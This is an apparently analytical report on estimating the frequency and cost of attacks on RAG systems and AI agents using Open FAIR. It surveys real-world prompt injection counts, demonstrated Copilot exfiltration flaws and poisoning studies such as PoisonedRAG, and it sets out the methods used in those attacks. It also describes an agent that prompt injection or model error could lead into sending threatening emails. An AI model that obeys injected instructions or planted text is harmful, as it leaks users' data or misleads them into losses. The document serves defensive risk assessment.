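O-RT ends its overview of the model with this sentence: "The Open FAIR risk factors are assumed to be independently identically distributed." Statisticians use "independently identically distributed" for repeated observations of one quantity, such as rolls of a die, where no roll affects another and the odds are the same every time.

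A sensible reading of the sentence is that the risk factors are independent of one another and that each is stationary, meaning that it keeps the same distribution from one attack or year to the next. The factors can't all have the same distribution, as the sentence literally says, because threat event frequency is a number of events per year, susceptibility is a probability and loss magnitude is an amount of money.

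In O-RA, the Open Group repeats the assumption in its instructions for defining a single loss scenario, and also treats the six forms of loss as statistically independent. The assumption therefore covers only the factors within one row. The company had to make a separate assumption about how rows A, B and C are related to draw up the table of probabilities above. The expected total of $320,000 doesn't depend on that second assumption, because averages add up whether or not the events are related.

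Within a row, the assumption can change the expected loss itself. Suppose row B alternates between quiet years, with 4 attacks and a susceptibility of 0.02, and busy years, with 20 attacks and a susceptibility of 0.08. The averages are still 12 and 0.05, and multiplying them gives 0.6 losses a year. But quiet years average 0.08 losses and busy years 1.6, so the true average is 0.84, and row B's expected annual loss is $336,000 instead of $240,000.

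A pattern like this is plausible, since attackers may send more emails after someone publishes a method that works. It also fits Open FAIR's account of attackers, in which the probability of action depends partly on how vulnerable the target appears. O-RA notes that many attackers are drawn to easier targets. If that is right, susceptibility affects threat event frequency, so the two factors are not independent.

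O-RA offers two useful warning labels for low frequencies that could change, but they don't alter the calculation. A risk is "fragile" if the company faces many attacks and a single control prevents most of the losses. It is "unstable" if losses are rare only because attacks are rare. Row C is close to unstable, since nearly a third of attacks succeed but only two happen each year. With four a year, its expected loss would be $60,000 and it would rank above row A.

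The Open Group probably kept the sentence in its 2025 revision, which produced O-RT 3.1 and O-RA 2.1. Linford and Brouch, who announced the new versions for the consortium, say the changes were limited to a new governance function in a US cybersecurity framework and small edits for consistency. They don't mention the assumption. The Open Group's *Security and Risk Management* page also says the project intended only "minor changes".

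The FAIR Institute states no such assumption in its standard. It also doesn't prescribe a distribution, and it lists as a misperception the belief that FAIR requires PERT, a common choice for ranges with a most likely value. Analysts can therefore model factors that move together. But anyone who multiplies an average frequency by an average cost assumes that the two are unrelated, whichever standard they follow.

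### FAIR-AIR

The FAIR Institute has adapted its method for AI as FAIR-AIR. The institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* sets out five steps: find where the AI risk comes from, describe specific scenarios, quantify them, choose treatments and make a decision. It lists five sources of risk, including staff using AI tools without approval, models hosted by someone else and attackers who use AI themselves.

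The playbook's sample result is a 5% chance in the next year that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model, at a cost of $5 million. The same formula gives an expected loss of $250,000 a year, almost the same as row B. At these rates, the playbook's leak would happen once every 20 years on average and row B's more than once every two years, so the company might reasonably insure against the first and fix the second.

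The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* extends FAIR-AIR to AI bought from other companies and names prompt injection as a threat. It also includes costs that a company might otherwise forget, such as the engineering time needed to replace a compromised model.

However, FAIR-AIR doesn't settle what counts as a loss. The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* summarises a 2023 conference session in which Brandon Sloane of Meta called it an "open question" whether a model's offensive joke is a loss event for every person who sees it. Rows B and C are easier, because a leak or a payment to a criminal is clearly a loss. In row A, the company would have to decide whether an employee glancing at a colleague's personnel file counts as a loss.

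### An agent that emails suppliers

The FAIR Institute's post *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies FAIR-AIR to an AI agent that checks a company's vendors for security problems. The agent reads public web pages about the vendors, compares them with internal records and emails the vendors to ask for fixes. A prompt injection or a mistake by the model could make the agent send a message that reads like blackmail or a legal threat.

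The agent scans 500 vendors a day, and the post assumes one bad email for every 200 scans. That makes 2.5 bad emails a day, but the post gives the figure as 2.5 a week. It puts the primary loss at $50,000 to $250,000 per incident and the total at $6 million to $12 million a year. The inputs give these results:

| Bad emails | Number a year | At $50,000 each | At $250,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 a week | 130 | $6.5 million | $32.5 million |
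| 2.5 each working day | 650 | $32.5 million | $162.5 million |
| 2.5 every day | 913 | $46 million | $228 million |

The post's lower figure of $6 million fits the weekly rate. Its upper figure of $12 million fits none of the rows, and the post doesn't explain it. With the correct daily rate, every estimate is at least $32.5 million, excluding the "millions" in secondary loss that the post mentions.

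The slip also affects the case for controls. The post recommends that a person approve each email, along with other measures costing $80,000 in all, and expects the yearly loss to fall below $50,000. At $50,000 per incident, that means fewer than one bad email a year can get through. The reviewer and the other controls together must therefore miss fewer than one in 913 if the agent drafts 913 bad emails a year, or fewer than one in 130 if it drafts 130. A person who approves hundreds of routine emails a day might miss too many to meet either limit.

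Even with the arithmetic corrected, the estimate isn't believable. A company that had paid to settle several complaints about its agent's emails would switch the agent off long before the 913th, and many vendors would ignore a strange message or ask what it meant. The assumed rate of one bad email in 200, the $50,000 minimum cost, or both are probably too high.

The example also blurs the factors that FAIR is supposed to separate. The post gives 500 scans a day as the threat event frequency, but most web pages contain no attack, so a scan is closer to a contact. Elsewhere the post puts susceptibility to targeted prompt injection near 1.0 for any agent with this combination of access, unless a person or some other check validates its actions. If susceptibility is that high and injection causes the bad emails, about one page in 200 must contain an attack, and the company would face 2.5 attacks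 a day, nearly all successful.

Model errors make this harder to interpret. FAIR allows accidents as threat events, but under O-RA, analysts should separate scenarios whose causes differ greatly in frequency or method. One control proposed in the post separates the session that reads web pages from the session that sends emails. This could stop an injected instruction from reaching the email session, but the model could still make up a threat there by itself.

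A second example in the same post is closer to row A. An employee asks a marketing agent for customer data they shouldn't see. The post estimates the cost at $200,000 but gives no frequency, so readers can't calculate an expected annual loss or rank the scenario against the vendor emails.

### $150 for each of 500,000 records

The same post estimates the damage from an agent that can read 500,000 customer records. At $150 per record, a figure it attributes to historical data or industry benchmarks, the "primary loss event" is $75 million.

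The $150 is close to the averages in the research firm Ponemon Institute's yearly study for IBM. CIO's *Ponemon* (2015) reported an average of $154 per record, and IBM's *2018 Cost of Data Breach Study* (2018) gave $148. But these averages come from breaches much smaller than 500,000 records. The breaches in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) ranged from 2,100 to 113,000 records. Fortune (2016) explained that the researchers left out breaches of more than about 100,000 records because they would skew the results. Security Magazine reported that, for the 2018 study, the researchers modelled breaches of over a million records separately, using data from 11 companies. A breach of 500,000 records falls between the two groups.

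Extending the average across that gap probably overstates the cost. A forensic investigation of 500,000 records doesn't cost ten times as much as one of 50,000, so the cost per record should fall as breaches get larger. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a whole breach at $4.99 million, a fifteenth of the post's figure.

CIO compared Ponemon's $154 per record with a much lower estimate of 58 cents from the telecoms company Verizon, based on 191 cyber insurance claims. At Verizon's rate, the 500,000 records would cost $290,000. Larry Ponemon, the institute's chairman, objected that insurance rarely covers the full cost of a breach and leaves out lost business. Claims do understate the total, but it is unclear how much of the 250-fold gap this explains.

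The $75 million also includes secondary loss. Fortune reported that indirect costs, such as brand damage and lost customers, made up 41% of the study's average in 2016. Under FAIR, most of these would count as secondary loss, with a probability below 100%.

Finally, the post assumes that an attacker who reaches the agent takes every record it can read. Some attacks would take far fewer. In row B, for example, each link can carry only as much data as fits in a web address. Losing all 500,000 records is a worst case, and O-RA requires analysts who use a worst case to pair it with its frequency, which is generally much lower. The post does not give that frequency.

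## How often RAG systems are attacked and what attacks cost

The company's analyst invented the figures of 50, 12 and 2 attacks a year for rows A, B and C. Real counts would be better. Since late 2025, several security teams have searched the web and email for injected instructions. They found many, but very few attempts to steal data, and their counts can't be converted directly into attacks per company.

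### Injected instructions on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest search for prompt injections in a population of known size. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After review, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million.

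They also queried two catalogues of internet-facing servers, which raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Those queries returned only the matching servers, not the number of servers without an injection, so only the Common Crawl figure can be used as a rate.

Khodayari and colleagues then sorted all the injections by purpose, sometimes giving one injection several labels:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
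|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The number of malicious cases depends on the definition. The researchers count up to 10,428 by classing disruption, promotion and theft as offensive, but only 13 of these involve theft. Nine of the 13 were attempts to obtain the AI system's standing instructions, and only four were attempts to obtain other secrets, as the email in row B would be. Even if all four came from Common Crawl, they would amount to one in 300 million addresses.

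The number of people behind the injections is also much smaller than the number of injections. One host had 2,180 of them, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total. In an estimate of threat event frequency, 2,180 copies of one sentence might count as a single event.

Google ran a similar search over several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It matched phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results, and checked them by hand. Most of the injections it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and the one example Google describes looked like a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

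Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where others have seen injections.

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases from data the company collects. They include pages that try to make an AI agent buy running shoes, send someone $5,000 or delete a database. On another page, a scammer tried to get an AI ad checker to approve a fraudulent advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case where this worked against an ad checker in use.

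Unit 42 classes 9.5% of attacker intents as attempts to get past AI content moderation and 14.2% as data destruction. It doesn't give the totals, so these percentages can't be converted into numbers of cases. It also rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a hidden request to delete a database is "critical" even if hardly any system would obey it. Google found similar destructive commands and thought the one it examined was unlikely to succeed.

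Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten verified cases, including attempts at financial fraud and access key theft. Lists like these show that people are attempting such attacks, but an analyst can't calculate an attack rate from them.

All four teams searched for instructions, and the false supplier notice in row C contains none. Their studies therefore provide no evidence about how often anyone plants false statements for a RAG system to retrieve.

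### Injected instructions in email

The company's assistant searches email, not the web, so email counts are closer to row B. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. It found 50 distinct prompts in which 31 companies tried to make an assistant remember them as trusted sources. Most companies hid the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button, so the attempt worked only if the user clicked it.

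All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, not hackers or scammers. Microsoft doesn't say how many emails carried the prompts or how many organisations received them. The study shows that ordinary marketers have started using such prompts, but it can't support an estimate of 12 data-stealing emails a year.

Automated counts can also be badly wrong. In a separate study, Microsoft (2026) counted emails containing invisible characters, which can hide instructions from human readers. The count went from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. An analyst who trusted it would have wrongly concluded that injection attempts rose sixtyfold overnight.

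The messages that Microsoft sampled came from a phishing campaign about business loans, which had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" to get past spam filters. They contained no instructions to an AI. Before the campaign, most of the search's matches were also harmless, such as test messages that researchers had forwarded. An earlier version of the search had flagged emails containing the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters.

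The company may do better by counting injection attempts itself. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that Microsoft's email filter detects these attempts and quarantines them as high-confidence phishing. The feature has been in public preview since July 2026. Someone would have to separate these messages from ordinary phishing and read them, since the filter could make mistakes.

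Older email threats are easier to count than prompt injection. Microsoft's (2026) review of email threats in the second quarter of 2026 describes an automated campaign of business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as someone the victim trusts. The campaign reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A risk register needs the number of organisations attacked, which none of the injection studies provides.

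### Demonstrated flaws and confirmed victims

The best-known cases involving RAG systems are flaws that researchers demonstrated. One is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that resembles row B. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, but that score doesn't measure how often anyone attempts an attack. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that an attacker needed no account and only one crafted email, but had to get past several defences, including Microsoft's injection detector. The exploit worked on a product in use, though Microsoft says nobody exploited the flaw outside the research.

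Researchers found several more flaws in 2026:

- **SearchLeak:** Varonis, a security company, found that a crafted link could make Copilot give away emails and authentication codes. The Next Web reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and had no evidence of malicious use.
- **Copilot summaries:** Researchers at Permiso showed that text in an email could put a convincing phishing message into Copilot's summary, as Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, reports.
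- **Bunq:** Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test on an online bank's assistant. They sent a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a phishing message.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates another attack, this time on an AI agent that works across a company's project records. Hidden instructions could make the agent leak tickets and internal documents despite the organisation's controls on web search.

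These cases are good evidence that attacks like row B are possible, so the analyst has a reason not to enter zero. They can't be used to estimate frequency or loss, because the researchers were testing the products.

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims as of May. This is fairly convincing, because Darktrace sells email security and would benefit from a larger number. More attacks may be coming. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that criminals are advertising injection tools by subscription on closed forums. The sellers evidently expect customers, but the advertisements don't show that anyone has used the tools successfully.

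### Attacks that nobody reports

There may have been more attacks than the handful with known victims. In row A, an employee who reads a restricted file has good reason not to report it. In row B, the stolen data leaves in a web request that may look normal. The Next Web notes that a filter checking a website's reputation would have passed SearchLeak's link, because it pointed to microsoft.com.

In row C, the company will notice the loss when the real supplier eventually complains about the missing money, but it may blame the clerk or a fraudulent email. To trace the error to the assistant, an investigator needs a record of the question, the answer and the passages the system retrieved. Many companies may not keep this record, or may delete it too soon. The searches that Microsoft recommends for finding planted prompts go back at most 30 days, but a false document can stay in a corpus for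 months.

Disclosure is also largely voluntary. Privacy laws often require companies to report leaks of personal data, but a company that acted on a wrong answer has little reason to tell anyone. If victims noticed one successful attack in five, traced a quarter of those to the assistant and made a tenth of the traced cases public, each public case would represent 200 successful attacks. Nobody knows the real fractions, so an analyst can't correct the public count for unreported attacks.

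Incident databases can also overstate harm and the number of attackers. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the flaw as directly causing harm through data theft, but there is no evidence that any theft took place. Another entry, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), attributes the hidden promotional prompts to over 50 companies, whereas Microsoft had counted about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

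### Attacks per company, per document or per question

Row B needs the number of malicious emails that reach this company's corpus each year, but the web studies count pages, so even an accurate count from them wouldn't supply it. If the company indexed 100,000 web pages, it could expect about 0.8 of them to contain an injection of some kind, based on the Common Crawl rate. That is the number present at one time rather than a yearly rate, because a page written in 2024 and left online would appear in every later scan.

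The web rate also averages over pages that nobody aimed at this company. A criminal who wants its data can email the company a malicious prompt, and that email would never appear in a public archive. The company's true rate could therefore be far higher than the web rate, or zero if no criminal wants its data.

The analyst also has to count attacks and estimate susceptibility at the same point, either before or after any filter. Suppose 120 malicious emails arrive each year, the spam filter removes 90% of them, and each of the 12 that reach the corpus has a 0.05 chance of causing a leak. The expected number of leaks is 0.6 a year, whether the analyst counts emails after the filter (12 × 0.05) or before it (120 × 0.005). But multiplying the 120 emails in the filter's log by the 0.05 from a test of the assistant gives 6 leaks a year, which is ten times too high.

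Counting by question changes the result again, because the system can retrieve the same email many times. Row B assumes a 0.05 chance of a leak per email. Suppose the chance were instead 0.05 per retrieval, and 30 questions retrieved each email before someone deleted it. If the retrievals were independent, each email would have a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of causing at least one leak, so about 9.4 of the 12 emails would succeed. At $400,000 per successful email, row B's expected annual loss would be about $3.8 million instead of $240,000.

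A year with no detected attacks also helps a company estimate its attack rate, but only if it knows what share of attacks its monitoring misses. Suppose malicious emails arrive at random at a steady average rate. If the monitoring catches every one and the average is three a year, there is only a 5% chance of a year with no detections, so such a year makes rates above three unlikely. If the monitoring catches only one in four, a year with no detections makes only rates above 12 a year unlikely, and 12 is the analyst's estimate for row B.

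### What leaks and wrong answers cost

Cost data is much better for leaks than for wrong answers, but it doesn't fit row B well. IBM's 2026 average of $4.99 million per breach is more than 12 times the analyst's $400,000, and using it would raise row B's expected loss to about $3 million a year. Row B would still rank first, but the company could justify spending 12 times as much on it.

IBM's average is probably too high for row B. The breaches in its 2024 study involved at least 2,100 records, while an injected email might leak one contract or a few lines of a board paper. Multiplying a cost per record by a small number of records probably gives too low a figure. At the 2018 average of $148, a leak of 50 records would cost $7,400, which might not cover the investigation.

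Insurance claims give a much lower cost per record than the surveys, partly because claims leave out lost business. An analyst could use both to set a wide range for row B, but would still have to judge which value in it is most likely.

The loss from a wrong answer often doesn't appear as a separate expense. Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which a planted prompt leads a finance chief's AI assistant to recommend a particular cloud provider, and the company signs a multi-year contract. The loss is the difference between that contract and the one the company would otherwise have signed. Nobody can observe the second contract, and the company may never learn that it made a worse choice.

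The loss in row C is easier to estimate because a criminal takes a definite sum of money, and the company can use its own payment records. If it pays a typical supplier $25,000 a month and the supplier complains after two missed payments, the loss is $50,000, less anything the bank recovers.

### Permissions and audience size

The cost of a leak depends heavily on what the assistant can read. The analyst assumed that half of row B's leaks would lead to claims and lost business, partly because the assistant's single account can read almost everything.

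Suppose the company limited each search to files that the employee asking may open, and this cut the chance that a leak leads to claims, and so to the $600,000 secondary loss, from 50% to 5%. Including the $100,000 investigation, the mean loss would be $100,000 + 0.05 × $600,000 = $130,000, and row B's expected annual loss would fall from $240,000 to $78,000. The number of attacks and their success rate would stay the same. Indexing less content has a similar effect, and The Next Web reports that Varonis recommends it to companies that use Copilot.

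For wrong answers, the number of people who receive and act on the answer matters more. Bunq has more than 20 million customers, but a payment description normally appears only in the recipient's own transactions. To reach 20 million customers, an attacker would have to send each of them €0.02, or €400,000 in total. The assistant that Vissers and Van hamme describe can also draw on product documentation, where a single false passage could reach every customer who asked about that product.

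The attack in row C reaches only the few clerks who ask where to send a supplier's money. The loss is limited mainly by how much the company owes that supplier. A false expenses policy could mislead the whole staff and still cost less if each wrong claim were only a few dollars.

### Which inputs the company could measure

The company could replace some of its invented figures with evidence from its own systems:

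| Input | Row A: employee | Row B: email | Row C: supplier document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | Chat and retrieval logs | Quarantined emails, with an unknown number missed | Uploaded files that change bank details |
| Susceptibility | Tests, if they resemble real attempts | Tests, if they resemble real emails | Tests, including what clerks do with the answer |
| Mean loss | Mostly judgement | Surveys and claims for a range, judgement within it | Payment records |

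Row A's attacks all happen in the company's own chat box, but they are hard to find by random sampling. If 100,000 sessions include 50 attempts, a sample of 1,000 sessions has a 61% chance of containing none. The company would do better to search for sessions in which the system retrieved a restricted file for someone without clearance, because row A's attacks can't succeed without that retrieval. Someone would still have to judge intent, since an employee who asks what a manager earns may not realise that the answer is restricted.

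For row C, the finance team could call every supplier whose uploaded files changed its bank details in the past year. This would give an actual count of false notices, unless attackers had since deleted some. It would also catch any that nobody had acted on yet.

Row B makes up three-quarters of the company's expected loss but has the weakest evidence. With the other estimates unchanged, it ranks above row A only if more than 2.5 malicious emails a year reach the corpus. If a year of perfect monitoring found no attacks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three a year, so the result wouldn't quite settle which row should come first.

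## Using attack success rates as probabilities

Row B's expected loss depends equally on the analyst's guesses that 12 malicious emails arrive each year and that 5% of them cause a leak. The 5% is the row's susceptibility. Researchers have published far more data on susceptibility than on attack frequency, because they have run thousands of test attacks on language models and RAG systems. They report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed. Copying that rate directly into the register as the susceptibility may be a mistake.

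Attack success rates can be used as probabilities only if the tested system resembles the company's, the test attacks resemble real ones, and a "success" in the test would be a loss for the company.

### From test results to dollars

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, turned test results for a RAG system into expected losses. They built a question-answering service on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and gave it a corpus of 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers. They attacked it with Garak, an automated scanner for language models, using five families of test prompts, or probes.

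They estimated probabilities with Laplace's rule of succession instead of using the raw success rates. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule estimates the probability as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The formula follows from assuming that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any test. It gives 50 successes in 50 trials a probability of 0.98 (51/52) rather than 1, and no successes in 50 trials a probability of 0.02 (1/52) rather than 0.

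Moulton and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation 10,000 times for each probe family. They drew the cost of each successful attack from a triangular distribution, which is defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. They took these values from IBM's 2024 report on data breaches.

| Probe family | Successes | Probability | Lowest, most likely and highest loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
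| Personal data: extract names and numbers | 50 of 50 | 0.98 | $5,000, $50,000, $500,000 | $181,223 |
| Latent injection: instructions in retrieved text | 160 of 160 | 0.99 | $1,000, $20,000, $200,000 | $73,310 |
| Prompt injection: instructions in the user's message | 500 of 500 | 1.00 | $1,000, $10,000, $150,000 | $53,718 |
| Divergence: make the model repeat a given string | 138 of 180 | 0.76 | $100, $1,000, $10,000 | $2,863 |
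| Attack generation: prompts written by another model | 1 of 25 | 0.07 | $500, $5,000, $100,000 | $2,598 |
| **Total** | | | | **$313,712** |

Moulton and colleagues repeated the tests with three controls. Access control, which withholds documents from users who lack the right attributes, cut the total to $18,966. Redaction software, which removes personal details from passages before the model reads them, cut it to $134,425. NeMo Guardrails, a tool that checks the model's finished answers against a set of rules, left it almost unchanged at $312,256.

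### Where that ranking comes from

The assumed losses, not the tests, determine the order of the three largest risks. The mean of a triangular distribution is (minimum + mode + maximum)/3, which gives mean losses of $185,000 for personal data, $73,667 for latent injection and $53,667 for prompt injection. Every attack in these three families succeeded, so the probabilities are close to 1 and the expected losses are within about 2% of those means. Latent injection would have had to succeed less than 73% of the time to fall below prompt injection.

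The highest loss also accounts for most of each mean. For personal data, the $500,000 maximum contributes 90% of the $185,000 mean, and the maximum is usually the figure an analyst knows least about. IBM's 2026 average cost for a whole breach is ten times that maximum.

The study doesn't include attack frequency, so its $313,712 is the expected cost of one attack from each family, not a yearly loss. Latent injection resembles row B, and prompt injection resembles row A. If attackers tried latent injection 12 times a year and prompt injection 50 times, as in those rows, latent injection would cost about $880,000 a year and prompt injection about $2.7 million, which would reverse their order.

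The same gap affects return on control, the study's measure of value for money, which divides the reduction in expected loss by the control's cost. Moulton and colleagues gave every control the same cost of $30,000 a year, so that the returns would differ only by the risk removed. Access control returned 9.83, redaction 5.97 and Guardrails 0.05. A company comparing real products would need their real prices, because redaction at $15,000 a year would return about 12, more than access control. The ratio also divides the savings from one attack of each kind by a full year's cost. If each kind of attack happened only once in ten years, access control would return slightly less than it cost.

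Its 94% reduction in loss is also less impressive than it looks, because Moulton and colleagues simulated access control by making the sensitive corpus unreachable. The assistant had no personal data to leak, so zero leaks in 50 attempts was almost guaranteed. A real policy has to give some employees access, and in row B the injected email acts through an employee who may be entitled to see the stolen data.

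The control also cut prompt injection from 500 successes to none, which is harder to explain because a typed instruction needs nothing from the corpus. Moulton and colleagues say that access control can deny or rewrite requests before they reach the model. But that should also have reduced divergence, which rose slightly from 138 successes to 146.

When a control blocks every attack, the risk estimated with Laplace's rule depends on how many attacks were tested. With access control in place, none of the 50 attacks succeeded, but personal data still has an expected loss of $3,157. If 500 attacks had failed instead, the rule would have given a probability of 1/502 and an expected loss of about $370. The extra testing would have cut the estimated risk by almost nine-tenths with no change to the system.

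The rule accounts for a small number of tests, but not for unrepresentative ones. Five hundred successes in 500 trials are strong evidence about Garak's prompts and this small model, but little evidence about an employee using the company's chat box or a commercial model trained to resist injection. None of the probes plants a false statement, so the company would need other experiments for row C.

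### Success rates for corpus poisoning

Much of the later research on poisoning builds on an experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five short passages to the corpus. Each passage has one part that gets it retrieved and another that supports the false answer. In the simplest version, the first part is the question, word for word. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, this made the system give the false answer 97% of the time, although the corpus held 2.68 million other texts.

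This attacker can't read the corpus or query the model, and in the simplest version doesn't know which retriever the system uses. But the attacker does know the exact wording of a question, and the researchers then ask that question. The 97% is therefore the probability that the answer changes *if* someone asks the question the attacker prepared for.

Susceptibility in row C is the probability that the company loses money. Suppose a false supplier notice changes the answer 90% of the time, there is a 50% chance that a clerk asks the relevant question before anyone removes the notice, and two-thirds of clerks who get the false answer pay without checking it. Susceptibility is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.30, the analyst's original figure. Entering 0.90 instead would triple row C's expected loss to $90,000 and move it above row A.

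Xu and colleagues found that most papers in the field test fixed targets that the attacker knows in advance. This was the main assumption in 33 of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, 54 of the 56 defence papers and 14 of the 15 evaluation studies. They conclude that headline success rates from different papers can't be ranked directly.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an attacker needs to know about a question to get a planted document retrieved. The researchers planted five documents for each question and varied how many of the question's words they contained. In a set of 162 long scientific questions, each with at least eight usable words, two randomly chosen words put a planted document in the top ten results for 39.5% of the questions, and four words did so for 89.5%. In a medical collection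 where questions averaged only 2.5 usable words, two words were enough for 84.8%.

These figures cover retrieval only, but they suggest that it is reasonable to assume the supplier in row C knows the question. A clerk who wants to pay a supplier will probably type its name and "bank details", and the supplier can guess that. The sender in row B has a harder job, because the email must match whatever an employee asks. The sender could improve the odds by writing about something many people look up, such as holiday allowances.

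### The same attack in a different corpus

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put 13 attacks through a common set of tests. They fixed 100 target questions for each category of attack and chose ones for which the undisturbed system did not already give the attacker's answer. They also enlarged each corpus twice by adding more texts that contain the correct answers. The results for three of the attacks on Natural Questions show how much this matters:

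| Corpus | PoisonedRAG, simplest version | Injected instruction | False "update" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 97% | 88% |
| More correct texts | 11% | 14% | 50% |
| Many more correct texts | 3% | 10% | 20% |

PoisonedRAG's attack success rate was 62% in the original corpus, well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the language model. Adding correct texts to the corpus cut the rate to 3%. In the original corpus, the retriever found only one correct text for most questions, which left room in the prompt for planted ones.

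The injected instruction tells the model to give the false answer, so the success rates of the two payloads in the table are directly comparable. Instructions succeed more often than false updates in the original corpus but less often in both enlarged ones. A ranking of injection and poisoning based on these rates would therefore depend on how often the corpus repeats the truth.

The false update is the closest of the three to row C. *DenialRAG* (2026), which introduces a later attack, describes the method as presenting the correct answer as outdated and the false one as newly verified. A notice that a supplier has changed banks does the same. If the company's corpus contains a dozen old invoices with the real account number, they may protect the company less against such a notice than against a plain contradiction.

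Defences also affect the two payloads differently. InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which passages to trust, cut the success rate of the injected instruction from 97% to 36%, but that of the false update only from 88% to 62%. TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts, cut both rates to about 5%.

Success rates also depend on the model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4 in tests of a full attack on five models. These percentages match 7 and 14 successes out of 15. If there were only 15 tests per model, 7 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 75%.

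Researchers disagree about which attacker is realistic. *DenialRAG* uses a single document, on the grounds that someone may be able to edit one page but not coordinate several. *InceptionRAG* (2026) allows a few documents and lets the attacker query the language model through its public interface. One document is the better assumption for row C because a supplier who uploaded five notices about the same account would look odd.

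### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers can also get different success rates from the same answers. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the false answer and omits the correct one. Many other studies check only for the false answer. The response "the new notice gives account X, but older invoices give account Y" would therefore count as a successful attack under the looser test but not under the stricter one, although a careful clerk who read it would probably call the supplier to check.

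Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the effect of such choices. They planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. They scored the answers by searching for the false answer's text, and then had a language model judge whether each response endorsed it:

| Scoring method | No defence | TrustRAG |
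|---|---|---|
| Response contains the false answer | 60 | 60 |
| Judge says the response endorses it | 35 | 11 |

TrustRAG had no net effect when measured by text search. It removed the false answer from 20 responses and introduced it in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read those 40 cases and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

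The second row of the table may be missing some successful attacks, because the judge's verdict was uncertain for 9 of the undefended responses and 10 of the TrustRAG ones.

The attack didn't cause 14 of the 60 matches, because the response had contained the false answer before the researchers planted anything. The company should run the same check for row C by asking about suppliers' accounts before it plants a test notice. If the assistant already mixes up two suppliers, the resulting losses belong in a row about errors.

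The studies' assumptions and scoring differ in ways that their headline rates hide:

| Study | What the attacker knows or can do | Questions fixed in advance? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Knows the question; can't read the corpus or query the model | Yes | System gives the false answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Knows the question for attacks that plant an answer; sometimes knows the retriever | Yes | A language model identifies the false answer |
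| *InceptionRAG* | Knows the question; can query the model | Yes | System gives the false answer |
| *Divide and Doubt* | Knows the question; can change only the corpus | Yes | False answer present, correct answer absent |
| Sung and colleagues | Knows none, some or all of the question's words | Yes | Planted document reaches the top ten |

### Filters that rank well and decide badly

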